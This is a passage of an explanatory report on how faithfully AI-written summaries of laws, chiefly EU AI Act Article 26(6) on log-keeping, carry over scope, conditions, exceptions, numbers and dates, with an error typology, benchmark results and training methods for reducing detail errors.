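# Faithfulness of AI-Written Explainers of Laws and Regulations Used for Compliance

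## What an explainer must carry over from a legal text

An AI-written explainer of a law is a summary, plain-language rewrite or answer that a language model writes for someone who wants to know what the law requires. For example, a compliance officer might paste a new regulation into a chatbot and ask for the main duties, or a café owner might ask whether she has to keep allergen records. Both get the rule in words that no legislature adopted, and may act on them without reading the law, so the explainer's *faithfulness* matters. Faithfulness is how closely the explainer matches its source provisions (the articles, sections or clauses that it restates), without adding or changing anything.

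### Who uses explainers

Surveys of compliance staff suggest that AI use is wide, though none of them measures the use of explainers of law specifically. The law firm White & Case's *2025 Global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2025) covered 265 senior compliance, legal and risk professionals. Of these, 36 percent reported using AI in both compliance work and internal investigations, and another 26 percent in compliance work only. Among the users, 88 percent summarised documents with it. Those documents could have been contracts or employees' emails rather than statutes, so at most 88 percent of the users were summarising law.

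A year later, Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) found that more than 83 percent of 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders reported that their organisations used AI. The survey was sponsored by konaAI, which sells AI software for compliance. But about 30 percent of compliance teams were not yet using AI for their own work, another 27 percent had used it for less than six months, and only 42 percent of respondents trusted what the tools produced.

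Members of the public also use AI to explain legal language. The legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people across the UK. Of the 1,428 who had been through a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had discussed it with an AI chatbot, according to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026). They commonly wanted legal jargon explained. One person pasted in an email from their own solicitor and asked for it "in normal person language". Only 6 percent of the chatbot users relied on AI alone.

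Governments have started to offer explainers themselves. More than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions on topics such as tax, benefits and visas in two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The government also promotes the tool to business owners for checking tax rules and understanding regulations in *Millions to get faster easier access to government support*.

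### Why a changed word matters more in law

A news summary can often be imprecise without harming its readers. If a newspaper reports that an automobile hit a wall, for example, the summary can say "vehicle" instead.

Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" in an explainer of Quebec law changes who a rule covers. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) point out in *JUDGEBERT* that an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle may move by mechanical or human force. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile. An explainer that turns a duty on automobile owners into a duty on vehicle owners would appear to extend it to bicycle owners.

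Beauchemin and colleagues call what was lost here *legal meaning*, as opposed to ordinary meaning. They define a rewrite as preserving legal meaning to the degree that it keeps the details and exceptions and does not distort the law. This is easy enough to judge for a single word but harder for whole sentences. When five law students scored 297 insurance sentences that GPT-4 Turbo had simplified, their agreement on legal meaning was 0.10, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Two of the students were consistently stricter than the rest. Judging whether a rewrite has kept the legal meaning is partly a matter of legal interpretation, on which trained people differ.

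Explaining a legal text calls for caution because legislatures define their terms, and lawyers generally assume that a different word means a different thing. A statute may state a condition only once, in three or four words, whereas a news story tends to repeat its main facts, so a slip in one sentence is corrected by the next. The reader of a legal explainer also usually has to act on it.

### Taking a rule apart: Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act

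Most compliance rules have the same few parts. The *addressee* is the person or body that bears the duty, and the *scope* is the set of things or situations the rule covers. The *obligation strength* is whether the rule requires, forbids, permits or merely recommends something. The other parts are the required act, any threshold or deadline, the conditions under which the duty holds, and the exceptions that lift it. All of these depend on definitions and cross-references, which are easy to overlook because they usually appear elsewhere.

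The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, has a short provision that contains every one of these. Article 26(6) deals with keeping logs. Three terms come first, two of them from the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act:

- A **deployer** is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.
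- A **provider** is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.
- A **high-risk** system is, roughly, one that belongs to certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or that serves a listed use, such as recruitment or education, and poses a significant risk there.

The last of these follows Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), who add in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that one organisation can be both provider and deployer.

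If a logistics company buys a tool for ranking job applications, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. The tool is very probably high-risk, because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. The table takes the official wording from the European Commission's *Article 26* page and applies each part to that company.

| Part of the rule | Wording in Article 26(6) | For the logistics company |
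|---|---|---|
| Addressee | "Deployers of high-risk AI systems" | The company itself; the vendor has its own article |
| Obligation strength | "shall" | A duty, not a recommendation |
| Required act | "keep the logs" | Retain them; this paragraph contains no duty to analyse or publish them |
| Scope | "automatically generated by that high-risk AI system" | The tool's own records, not the recruiters' notes |
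| Condition | "to the extent such logs are under their control" | Logs that only the vendor can reach fall outside |
| Threshold | "a period appropriate to the intended purpose", "at least six months" | Possibly longer than six months |
| Exception | "unless provided otherwise in applicable Union or national law" | Another law may set a different period |
| Definitions and cross-references | "deployers", "high-risk", "logs", "intended purpose" | The company has to look in Articles 3, 6 and 12 as well |

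Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs, and the actual period is whatever suits the system's intended purpose. The law defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as set out in documents such as the instructions for use and the sales materials. The company's retention period therefore depends partly on documents the provider wrote. If rejected applicants have, say, a year to bring a discrimination claim, six months of logs may well be too short. An explainer with only "keep logs for six months" presents the minimum as the full requirement.

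The condition about control also appears in Article 19 of the Act, which puts a matching duty on providers for the logs under their control (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Together, the two articles divide responsibility for the logs according to who controls them. If an explainer omits this condition, the logistics company may conclude that it has to extract records from its vendor.

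Under the exception, another law might require a longer or shorter period. The paragraph specifically mentions data-protection law, which generally favours deleting personal data once it is no longer needed. The *Article 19* page on a widely used AI Act website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has a summary that an AI tool called CLaiRK generated and the site's staff then edited. The summary replaces the law's "unless provided otherwise" with "or longer if required by EU or national laws", and gives data protection as the main example. A provider who relies on the summary would learn that other laws can lengthen the period but not that they can shorten it, and might keep personal data for longer than the law allows.

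The sentence leaves out what a log is and when the obligation applies, both of which the company needs to know. The meaning of a log comes from Article 12, under which high-risk systems must allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The amending act of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, left the wording of Article 26(6) unchanged but postponed its application to December 2027 at the earliest.

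The second subparagraph requires financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law to keep the logs as part of the documentation they already maintain under that law. The correct explanation for a bank therefore differs from the one for the logistics company, even if both use the same recruitment tool.

### Faithful, correct, complete

When people ask whether an explainer is "accurate", they tend to combine three separate properties. Faithfulness is how well the explainer matches its source provisions, correctness is how well it matches the law in force, and completeness is how fully it covers the obligations, conditions and exceptions its reader needs. An explainer can have one of these properties without the others.

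Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers to take measures to *ensure*, as best they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of the AI systems they work with. Since 27 July 2026 they need only take measures to *support its development*, and the new text adds that nobody has to guarantee a specific level in any individual, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page shows. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a law firm's guide, predates the change. A model could summarise that guide, or the 2024 Act itself, accurately and still overstate today's duty because the source is out of date.

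An explainer based on an inaccurate copy of the law can misstate it, just like one based on an outdated copy. An online AI Act browser from the software consultancy INNOQ omits the period "appropriate to the intended purpose" from Article 26(6) and limits the exception to longer periods, including any that the instructions for use require. The official wording differs on all of these points, so even a careful summary of INNOQ's version would misstate the article.

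A summary can be legally correct and still unfaithful to the text it summarizes. Suppose a user supplies only Article 26(6) and asks for a summary, and the model adds that providers must also keep logs. The addition is accurate, because Article 19 requires it, but it appears nowhere in the supplied text. A reviewer who has only Article 26(6) cannot tell this addition from an invented one.

Completeness, unlike faithfulness, depends on the reader, so an explainer can be faithful and still leave out a rule that some readers need. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, gives an unusually good one-sentence paraphrase of Article 26(6). The sentence keeps the control condition, the appropriate period, the six-month minimum and the exception. It doesn't mention financial institutions, which is probably fine for the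 small and mid-sized companies the IAPP article addresses, but a small lender would miss the rule on where its logs belong.

An omission can also change the meaning of what remains. The European Commission's summary of Article 26, which carries a warning that such summaries are not binding, reduces paragraph 6 to "keep logs for at least six months". The summary is incomplete because it leaves out the separate rule for banks, but it is also unfaithful because leaving out "unless provided otherwise" makes the six-month rule too broad.

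Even a complete explainer can mislead readers if it gives the conditions too late. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which tried GOV.UK Chat on tax questions, warned in the magazine Tax Adviser that users may rely on an answer's opening statement and miss the conditions that follow.

### How a language model writes a summary

A language model writes a summary one word or word fragment at a time. From the prompt, which contains the user's instruction and perhaps the law itself, it calculates how likely each word or fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The probabilities reflect patterns in the text it was trained on. No step in this process checks that every clause of the source is included, so an "unless" appears in the summary only if it is likely enough at the right point. Many current models draft some reasoning before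 they answer, and they can compare a draft with the source when a user asks, which may catch a missing clause, although they write the comparison by the same process.

Including the provision in the prompt makes a large difference, because the output then depends partly on its exact words and anyone can compare the two. Patterns from training still influence the output, which is one way a duty that belongs to providers could end up by mistake in a summary of Article 26(6).

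When a model answers a question without a copy of the Act, it relies on an imprecise memory of the versions, commentaries and blog posts in its training data, which includes nothing from after training ended. A model whose training stopped before July 2026 would very likely reproduce the old Article 4. With no supplied text to compare the answer against, the reader cannot check its faithfulness until someone looks up the provision.

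Retrieval is an intermediate case. The system searches a collection of legal texts and places the passages it finds in the prompt, and the model writes from those. The reader can check the answer against these passages, but the search chose them. If the retrieved passage from Article 26(6) ends after the first subparagraph, the prompt will not include the rule for banks. A bank could then receive an answer that matches the passage exactly but omits the rule that applies to banks.

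## The ways an explainer can misstate a legal obligation

An explainer can misstate any part of a legal rule. The table lists ten types of error, with a false version of Article 26(6) for each and the mistake a business would make by following it. The business is the logistics company that uses a tool to rank job applications, except in one row about a bank. The false versions are fictional, but several closely resemble sentences on real compliance websites.

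| Error | False version | What the business would do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope error | "Companies must keep the logs of every AI system they use for at least six months." | Pay to store logs from its translation tool and office chatbot |
| Category error | "Your customer chatbot is a high-risk system, so you must keep its logs." | Take on all the duties for high-risk systems for a tool outside that class |
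| Wrong addressee | "The provider of a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months." | Leave the job to the vendor and delete the logs on its own servers |
| Changed obligation strength | "Companies should keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months." | Treat the duty as good practice and drop it when storage gets expensive |
| Changed threshold, unit or date | "Keep the logs for at least six weeks." | Delete the logs some twenty weeks too early |
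| Dropped condition | "Keep all logs that the system generates for at least six months." | Demand, and perhaps pay for, logs that only the vendor can reach |
| Dropped exception | "Keep the logs you control for as long as the system's purpose warrants, and at least six months." | Keep applicants' data even where another law sets a shorter period |
| Dropped duty | An accurate account of the first subparagraph, with nothing on financial institutions | A bank would store the logs outside the documentation where they belong |
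| Inconsistent terms | "Deployers must keep the logs they control. Operators must hold records for at least six months." | Conclude that the six months bind only the vendor |
| Invented duty | "Keep the logs for at least six months and send them to the regulator once a year." | Send applicants' data to an authority that did not ask for it |

### Telling scope errors from category errors

A scope error misstates what a rule covers, while a category error puts a person or thing in the wrong legal class. Both can lead to the same behaviour. The logistics company will start storing its chatbot's logs whether it believes that every AI system needs them or that the chatbot is high-risk. The category error usually has larger consequences, because a legal class brings many duties with it. A company that thinks its chatbot is high-risk would also assign trained staff to oversee it and monitor how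 it operates, as other paragraphs of Article 26 require for high-risk systems.

Some category errors involve a class that the law does not contain. One plausible-sounding example is "Keep the logs of limited-risk systems for three months." The AI Act defines no "limited risk" class, although AI assistants sometimes treat the term as a legal class.

A reviewer can tell the two errors apart by comparing the explainer's rule with the source provision. A rule that is too wide or too narrow is a scope error, while a correct rule applied to the wrong kind of system or person is a category error. This test works for most sentences, but some cases in the AI Act are harder to classify.

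An explainer can classify an AI system correctly and still cite an obligation that doesn't apply to it. Suppose a logistics company's forklifts have an AI system that brakes when someone steps in the way, and the forklifts need a safety assessment by an outside body. The braking system is then high-risk under the EU AI Act. But the amending act of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved machinery to a different section of the Act's list of regulated products. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in that section, and Article 26 is not one of them. An explainer that says the company must keep the braking system's logs under Article 26(6) because the system is high-risk therefore misstates the law.

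"Machinery is no longer high-risk, so you need not keep the logs" has the opposite problem. The company would do nothing wrong by following it, because Article 26(6) doesn't apply, but the sentence gets the risk class wrong. The same sentence could harm a forklift manufacturer, because the EU's machinery law is due to gain its own requirements for high-risk AI by August 2028, and these must reflect providers' log-keeping duty.

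Errors about quality control are harder to classify. Under the new Article 6(1a), an AI system does not count as a safety component if it is used only for *non-safety* aspects of things like convenience, performance or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), a system does count if its failure would endanger health and safety. The sentence "AI for quality control is not a safety component" in an explainer is therefore a scope error, because it widens the carve-out in Article 6(1a). A factory that relies on that sentence to classify a brake-inspection camera then makes a category error. It is sensible to count the error once, under Article 6(1a), the provision that the explainer was restating.

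Both labels fit the error of overlooking private use. The sentence "Anyone who uses a high-risk AI system must keep its logs" would cover a job seeker who tries out a CV-scoring tool at home, but the Act excludes her twice. The definition of a deployer, which the Future of Life Institute prints alongside Article 26, leaves out personal, non-professional use. Article 2(10) separately exempts individuals who use AI in a purely personal activity, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The sentence therefore treats a non-deployer as a deployer and also overstates the Act's scope. Calling it a scope error is simpler because the sentence does not name a class, but either label is acceptable.

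### Addressees and obligation strength

The false version that names the wrong addressee almost correctly states Article 19, which sets the matching duty for providers. A reviewer who looked up "providers" and "logs" would find that article and might approve the sentence, even though the logistics company had asked about its own duties.

Some provisions don't state who must comply. The first sentence of Article 12 places the requirement on the system itself: "High-risk AI systems shall technically allow" automatic recording (Springlex, *Article 12 Record-keeping*). A plain-language explainer will usually need to add who must make this happen, which Article 16 identifies as the provider. If it names deployers instead, the logistics company might hire a developer to build logging into software that it bought.

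An explainer can understate or overstate how binding a provision is. In Article 26(6), the obvious risk is that "shall" becomes "should". The opposite error could easily happen with the new Article 4a, which the logistics company might consult when checking its tool for bias. The article permits deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, but makes clear that they are not obliged to. An explainer that turned "may" into "must" could lead the company to ask every applicant for their ethnicity.

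### Numbers and dates

A wrong number in an explainer can come from the user's own question. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes asking a model whether a hydrogen storage facility operating at 75 megapascals complied with Chinese standards. The limit was 70, but the model gave it as 75, apparently copying the number from the question. Similarly, if the logistics company asked, "We delete our logs after 90 days, is that allowed?", the model could wrongly give 90 days as the minimum retention period.

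An explainer can also give the correct number with the wrong wording around it. "Keep the logs for up to six months" has the correct figure and unit but turns a minimum retention period into a maximum.

Explainers get dates wrong mostly because laws change. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original date was 2 August 2026, which still appears in a copy of the Future of Life Institute's page on Article 19. That copy also labels it the "date of entry into force", although the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its provisions apply in stages. A business that confuses entry into force with application may think that a rule binds it well before it does.

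An explainer can mislead the logistics company even if it gives the correct date. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market before the rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of the amending act), the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. If the vendor first sold the tool in 2025 and does not significantly change its design, "You must keep its logs from 2 December 2027" is wrong. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

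### Omissions

Dropped conditions and dropped exceptions are logically similar, since "unless B" amounts to "only if not B". They are worth separating because a reader may notice one and miss the other. The logistics company knows whether it controls its logs, so it might question a duty to keep logs it has never seen. The exception depends on other laws, which the company may not have read, so nothing would alert it that the exception is missing.

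Blue Note Logic, a website that lists duties under the AI Act, includes the appropriate period and the six-month minimum in its version of Article 26(6) but omits the control condition and the exception. The official wording is available under the same entry. The European Commission's summary of Article 26 also omits a condition. It says deployers must "manage input data", whereas paragraph 4 requires them to ensure the quality of input data only to the extent that they control it.

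INNOQ's AI Act browser leaves out one of the duties in Article 26(5). That paragraph requires deployers who have reason to think that a system may present a risk to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and to suspend its use. INNOQ's version includes the duty to inform but not the duty to suspend, so a company could follow it exactly and keep using a dangerous system.

### Inconsistent terms and invented duties

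If a legal explainer varies its terms for the same party, that party's duties can seem to fall on different people. Replacing "deployer" with "operator" is particularly risky because the AI Act uses "operator" as an umbrella term that also covers providers, importers and distributors.

Beauchemin and colleagues asked their law students to mark consistency errors only when a rewrite alternates between terms. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout doesn't count as one, although the rule then covers bicycles too. Under the table's categories, that change is a scope error.

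Invented duties usually have some basis in the law. The annual report to the regulator in the table is adapted from Article 26(10), which requires yearly reports from deployers of one type of biometric identification system used in criminal investigations. A reviewer who searched Article 26 for "annual reports" would find the phrase.

Agent Liability EU, a website about duties under the AI Act, says deployers must keep logs for at least six months, or for at least a year if they exercise public authority or are EU institutions. Article 26 sets the six-month minimum but has no one-year rule. A year might be appropriate for some public bodies, but a town council that followed the site would keep its logs for a year without asking whether the AI system's purpose called for that.

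It is unclear whether people or models wrote the sentences on these websites, so they show that the errors occur in practice but not how often models make them.

### Overstated and understated duties

If an explainer understates a duty, a business that relies on it can end up breaking the law. Overstated duties cost businesses money, even if doing too much keeps them on the safe side. Lawmakers take that cost seriously. One reason the EU narrowed its definition of a "safety component" in July 2026 was that the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk.

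An explainer that overstates a duty can also lead a company to break a different law. A recruitment tool's logs are likely to contain personal data, and the AI Act's amended Article 2(7) leaves EU data protection law intact, with exceptions for two articles unrelated to keeping logs. So if the logistics company keeps applicants' data for too long because of an explainer's mistake, it can't cite the AI Act as an excuse.

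The type of error doesn't always determine whether an explainer overstates or understates a duty. Omitting the exception from Article 26(6) overstates the duty where national law requires companies to delete the logs after three months, and understates it where national law requires them to keep the logs for two years. An explainer written to be strict could therefore still get the law wrong in both directions.

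### How published schemes compare

Researchers have made several lists of error types, each for a different purpose. Liu and colleagues use five error types in DetailBench, a test set built from 172 real regulatory documents and 150 synthetic ones. Beauchemin and colleagues use four in FrJUDGE, their set of simplified insurance sentences. Baral (*LEXFLIP*, 2026) made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, mostly in six families, to test whether automatic scores would detect that the law had changed. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (*From Tokens to Semantics*, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 a list of ten error types for judging summaries of financial texts. The matches in the table are approximate.

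| Error | DetailBench | FrJUDGE | LexFlip | Pawar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope error | Scope | Confusion | Scope | Over-generalisation |
| Category error | None | Confusion | Class shift (outside the six) | None |
| Wrong addressee | Scope | Confusion | Party | Entity swap |
| Changed strength | Level | Confusion | Modality, polarity | Negation flip, omission of qualifiers |
| Changed threshold, unit or date | Threshold, unit | Confusion | Quantum, temporal | Numerical error, temporal confusion |
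| Dropped condition | Condition | Omission | None | Omission of qualifiers |
| Dropped exception | Condition | Omission | None | Omission of qualifiers, negation flip |
| Dropped duty | None | Omission | None | None |
| Inconsistent terms | None | Consistency | None | None |
| Invented duty | None | Hallucination | None | Detail fabrication, unsupported inference, causal fabrication |

DetailBench is the closest to compliance work, but it would miss an invented duty. Its error rate is the share of details in the correct answer that a model gets wrong, so it does not count anything the model adds. It also treats two scopes or conditions as the same if enough of their words overlap, and human reviewers check only borderline cases. Replacing "unless" with "where" in the twenty-word exception in Article 26(6) would reverse its meaning, but 95 percent of the words would still match, which is enough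 to pass without review.

FrJUDGE covers every row only because its "confusion" label includes any mismatch between the source and the rewrite. The label doesn't distinguish "must" becoming "may" from six months becoming six weeks. Each error also lowers the score by one point, however serious it is.

More than half of the edits in LexFlip change "must" to "may" or the reverse. Each edit changes only a word or two, so there are no missing clauses or invented duties. However, LexFlip also swaps "and" with "or", a change the other lists don't mention. Article 26(5) requires a deployer to tell the provider or distributor *and* the authority about a risk. An explainer that replaced this "and" with "or" would in effect drop a duty, because the deployer could skip the authority.

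Pawar and colleagues wrote their list for financial texts, and it covers claims that go beyond the source. It has a label for a claim that becomes too broad or too definite, but not for a rule that becomes too narrow or a "shall" that becomes "should". It also includes merged claims, which are easy to make when explaining Article 26(6). For example, "Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months as part of their financial services documentation" merges the general rule with the rule for banks. The result is a scope error, so merging is better understood as a cause of errors than as a separate type.

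Only FrJUDGE has a label for dropped duties and inconsistent terms. Category errors fit only FrJUDGE's catch-all label and a group of edits that Baral reports separately, even though one wrong classification can affect a dozen duties.

### Why these errors are hard to see

An invented citation is fairly easy to catch, because a reader can look it up and find that the article doesn't exist. Most of the false versions above would pass that test, because Article 26(6) exists, is about logs, and contains a six-month period. The one-year rule on Agent Liability EU is easier to catch because the site happens to cite the wrong paragraph, Article 26(5). A reader who looks there will find duties about monitoring and incidents and become suspicious. If the site had cited the correct paragraph, the same reader would have found "six months" and might have stopped there.

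Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish fabricated claims from errors of detail, which change one element of a claim and leave its structure intact. These errors require very little change to the text. In LexFlip, the edited sentences share on average 93 percent of their words with the originals, and they remain grammatical and sound like statutes. The correct parts also make the wrong part more believable, since a reader who finds three details correct has less reason to check the fourth.

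Asking the model again may not help either. Pawar and colleagues had models summarise synthetic financial texts ten times each, and grouped the summaries by meaning. In 99 percent of the cases where the summary was wrong, all ten fell into a single group. This suggests that the models repeated their mistakes, but the grouping may have been too coarse. It relied on a numerical measure of similarity between texts, and Baral found that such measures barely change when "must" is replaced with "may". Some of the ten summaries could therefore have differed in legally important details and still been grouped together.

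## Errors made when condensing or rewriting a provision

Even with the right provision in the prompt, a model can misstate it while shortening or simplifying it. This can involve choosing what to keep, splitting long sentences, replacing technical terms and merging similar rules. Older software performed some of these steps one at a time, so its mistakes are easy to trace. A modern language model does them all at once, and the reader sees only the result.

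### Four steps and the errors they produce

An explainer is usually much shorter than the law it explains. The AI Act has more than 110 articles, so a 500-word summary has fewer than five words per article. Conditions and exceptions are easy to drop because a sentence usually still reads well without them. The errors made in choosing what to keep are therefore mostly omissions.

Technical limits sometimes determine what a summary leaves out. In *LongDoc Summarization using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models for Food Safety Regulations*, Rocchietti, Rulli and colleagues (2024) summarised thousands of food-safety documents on hardware that could not handle the longest ones. For one model, they kept only the first 40,000 characters of each document. For another, they split the documents into 30,000-character pieces and had the model summarise each piece separately. If a summary reached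 its length limit mid-sentence, they deleted the unfinished sentence.

If the AI Act were cut off after 40,000 characters, the text would end in the recitals, long before Article 1. Splitting the Act into pieces would lose less, but Article 3, which defines "deployer", would be in a different piece from Article 26. Many current models can process the whole Act at once, but software built on them may still cut long documents without telling the user.

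Splitting sentences can turn a condition into a duty. A model might split Article 26(6), which is one long sentence, into "Deployers must keep the logs. The logs must be under their control. Deployers must keep them for at least six months." The condition about control, which limits the duty to keep logs, now looks like a separate duty to get control of them. The logistics company might then start demanding the logs from its vendor.

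Replacing a term can change who has to comply. The system in *Unsupervised Simplification of Legal Texts* (Cemri, Çukur and Koç, 2022) looks for words that are rare in film subtitles, or much more common in US Supreme Court cases than in subtitles. It hides each of these words and uses a small language model trained on legal text to suggest substitutes. It then ranks the substitutes by how well they fit the sentence, how close they are in meaning to the original word, and how short and common they are.

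In the worked example, the original sentence says that before filing for divorce "the plaintiff must have lived within the state at least one year". The system replaced "plaintiff" with "spouse". The plaintiff is the person who files, but "spouse" could mean either partner. A woman who moved to the state last month, and whose husband has lived there for ten years, could conclude from the new sentence that she can file now. The system's ranking does not check whom a word refers to.

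A language model could make a similar mistake by replacing "deployer" with "user" to make Article 26(6) easier to read. Readers might then think that the individual recruiters who work with the tool have to keep the logs.

Merging two rules tends to remove whatever distinguishes them. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act are similar, so a model might combine them as "Providers and deployers must keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months." This keeps the six-month minimum but drops the condition that each party keeps only the logs under its control, which divides the work between them. The merged sentence therefore misstates the scope of both parties' duties.

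### How often models get the details wrong

The most direct measurements come from DetailBench, the test set by Liu and colleagues. Its 172 real documents are 65 Chinese national standards on hydrogen, 31 parts of the US Code of Federal Regulations on transport and the environment, and 76 EU regulations on topics such as clean energy and pressure equipment. Some of the Chinese standards are reconstructions from public information, because the full texts were hard to get. DetailBench also includes 150 synthetic documents made from templates.

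In each test, a model receives one to fifteen documents and a question about whether a facility complies. It must give a verdict, list the rules that apply and quote the passages it relied on. Liu and colleagues break every rule into five details: a threshold, a unit, a scope, an obligation strength and the conditions under which the rule holds. For example, the rule that storage pressure in stationary tanks shall not exceed 70 megapascals (MPa) has a threshold of 70, a unit of MPa, a scope of stationary tanks, a strength of "shall" and no conditions.

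Three experts recorded the correct details, and the Detail Error Rate (DER) is the share of them that the model got wrong:

DER = (1 / K) × Σᵢ Σₖ [d̂ᵢₖ ≠ dᵢₖ]

Here dᵢₖ is the correct value of detail *k* in test question *i*, and d̂ᵢₖ is the model's value. The bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and K is the total number of details across all questions. If a model gets 16 out of 100 details wrong, its DER is 0.16.

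Without special training or examples, GPT-4o had a DER of 0.16 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.18. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had a DER of 0.28, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B had 0.14. These models all date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published DetailBench scores for models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models are probably better at this, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would perform.

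GPT-4o got 22 percent of the compliance verdicts wrong. Only 58 percent of its quotations matched the source, even though close paraphrases counted as matches. A quotation in an explainer may therefore not be the law's actual wording.

The table gives one real mistake of each type, made by an untrained model. The rates are for Qwen2.5-7B before and after the training described below.

| Detail | Rule in the source | Model's version | DER before | DER after |
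|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Pressure of at most 70 MPa | At most 75 MPa | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Unit | 500 kilograms a day | 500 cubic metres a day | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Scope | Stationary storage only | All hydrogen storage systems | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Strength | Operators "shall" hold certification | Operators "should" receive training | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Condition | Certification needed above 50 MPa | Certification needed for operators | 0.26 | 0.10 |

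Numbers and units had the highest error rates, even though a model only has to copy them. This could be partly because the marking required them to match exactly, but let scopes and conditions pass with some words missing.

The certification error is more serious than its label indicates. The model changed "shall" to "should", but it also changed the required act from holding a certificate to receiving training. DetailBench has no slot for the act a rule requires, so it would not count the second change as an error.

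In the hydrogen case described earlier, the model made the 75 MPa mistake by copying the facility's own pressure into the rule, which made an illegal pressure look legal. It also cited the wrong passage and left out the certification requirement.

Qwen2.5-7B did worse on longer inputs, with a DER of 0.22 on inputs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or word fragments), 0.29 on inputs up to 32,000, and 0.36 on inputs up to 64,000. Giving the model only the five most relevant passages instead of the full input reduced its overall DER from 0.28 to 0.23.

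The rise in errors with input length needs some caution, however, because longer inputs also had more documents, and some had padding. In the 75 MPa case, only about 2,000 of the 25,000 tokens were regulation. Liu and colleagues list the model's limit as 32,000 tokens, which the longest inputs exceeded, so some errors at that length may come from text the model could not process properly. The increase might be smaller for a model with a higher limit.

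### Training a model to get details right

Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce these errors with a method they call DetailDPO. It builds on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The training makes the model more likely to write that answer and less likely to write the other.

In ordinary DPO, the two answers in a pair may differ in dozens of ways, and the model gets no indication of which difference mattered. In DetailDPO, a program creates each pair by making a single change to a correct answer, such as raising a limit by 10 to 20 percent, replacing "shall" with "should" or deleting a condition.

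DPO minimises −log σ(βΔ), where Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one, β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The words before the changed detail are identical in both answers, so their contributions to the training signal cancel exactly. The words after it contribute a little because the text before them differs slightly. Liu and colleagues measured a signal 3.8 times as strong at the changed words as elsewhere, compared with 1.1 times for ordinary pairs.

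After this training, the DER of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.28 to 0.11, below GPT-4o's 0.16, though GPT-4o might have done better with a more careful prompt. Ordinary DPO lowered the 7B model's DER to 0.15, and training on correct answers alone lowered it to 0.19. Qwen2.5-72B's DER fell from 0.14 to 0.06, the lowest in the study.

The trained 7B model still did worse on long inputs, with a DER of 0.15 on the longest ones. It also improved less outside regulation, where its DER fell from 0.26 to 0.15 on financial filings and from 0.24 to 0.14 on medical guidelines. The training targeted the same five details that the test measures, so it is unclear whether it would also reduce other errors, such as invented duties. People who paste a regulation into a chatbot also cannot retrain the model themselves.

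### How small error rates add up

A reader usually relies on several details at once, so at an error rate of 0.06, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is higher than 0.06. If each detail has probability *p* of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* details is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Ten details is not many for an explainer, since the first subparagraph of Article 26(6) alone has about eight, counting the addressee, the act and the exception. At the lowest error rate in the study, 6 percent per detail, an explainer with ten details has about a 46 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.94¹⁰). At GPT-4o's rate of 16 percent, the chance is 83 percent. For all ten details to be right 95 percent of the time, the error rate per detail would have to be about half a percent.

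Errors are probably not independent, since a model that misreads a document might get several details wrong together. At the same average error rate, this clustering would leave more explainers free of errors. If each explainer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, a 16 percent error rate would affect only 16 percent of explainers. The true share is between 16 percent and the share expected if errors were independent.

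Although Liu and colleagues say that human checks remain essential for safety, they suggest that a DER of 0.06 would let auditors concentrate on flagged cases instead of rechecking every detail. One reason to doubt this is that, at that rate, nearly half of ten-detail explainers could have a mistake, and the rate doesn't show which ones. Skipping the unflagged details would be safe only if the flags caught almost all the errors.

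### Simplified insurance clauses and the people who judged them

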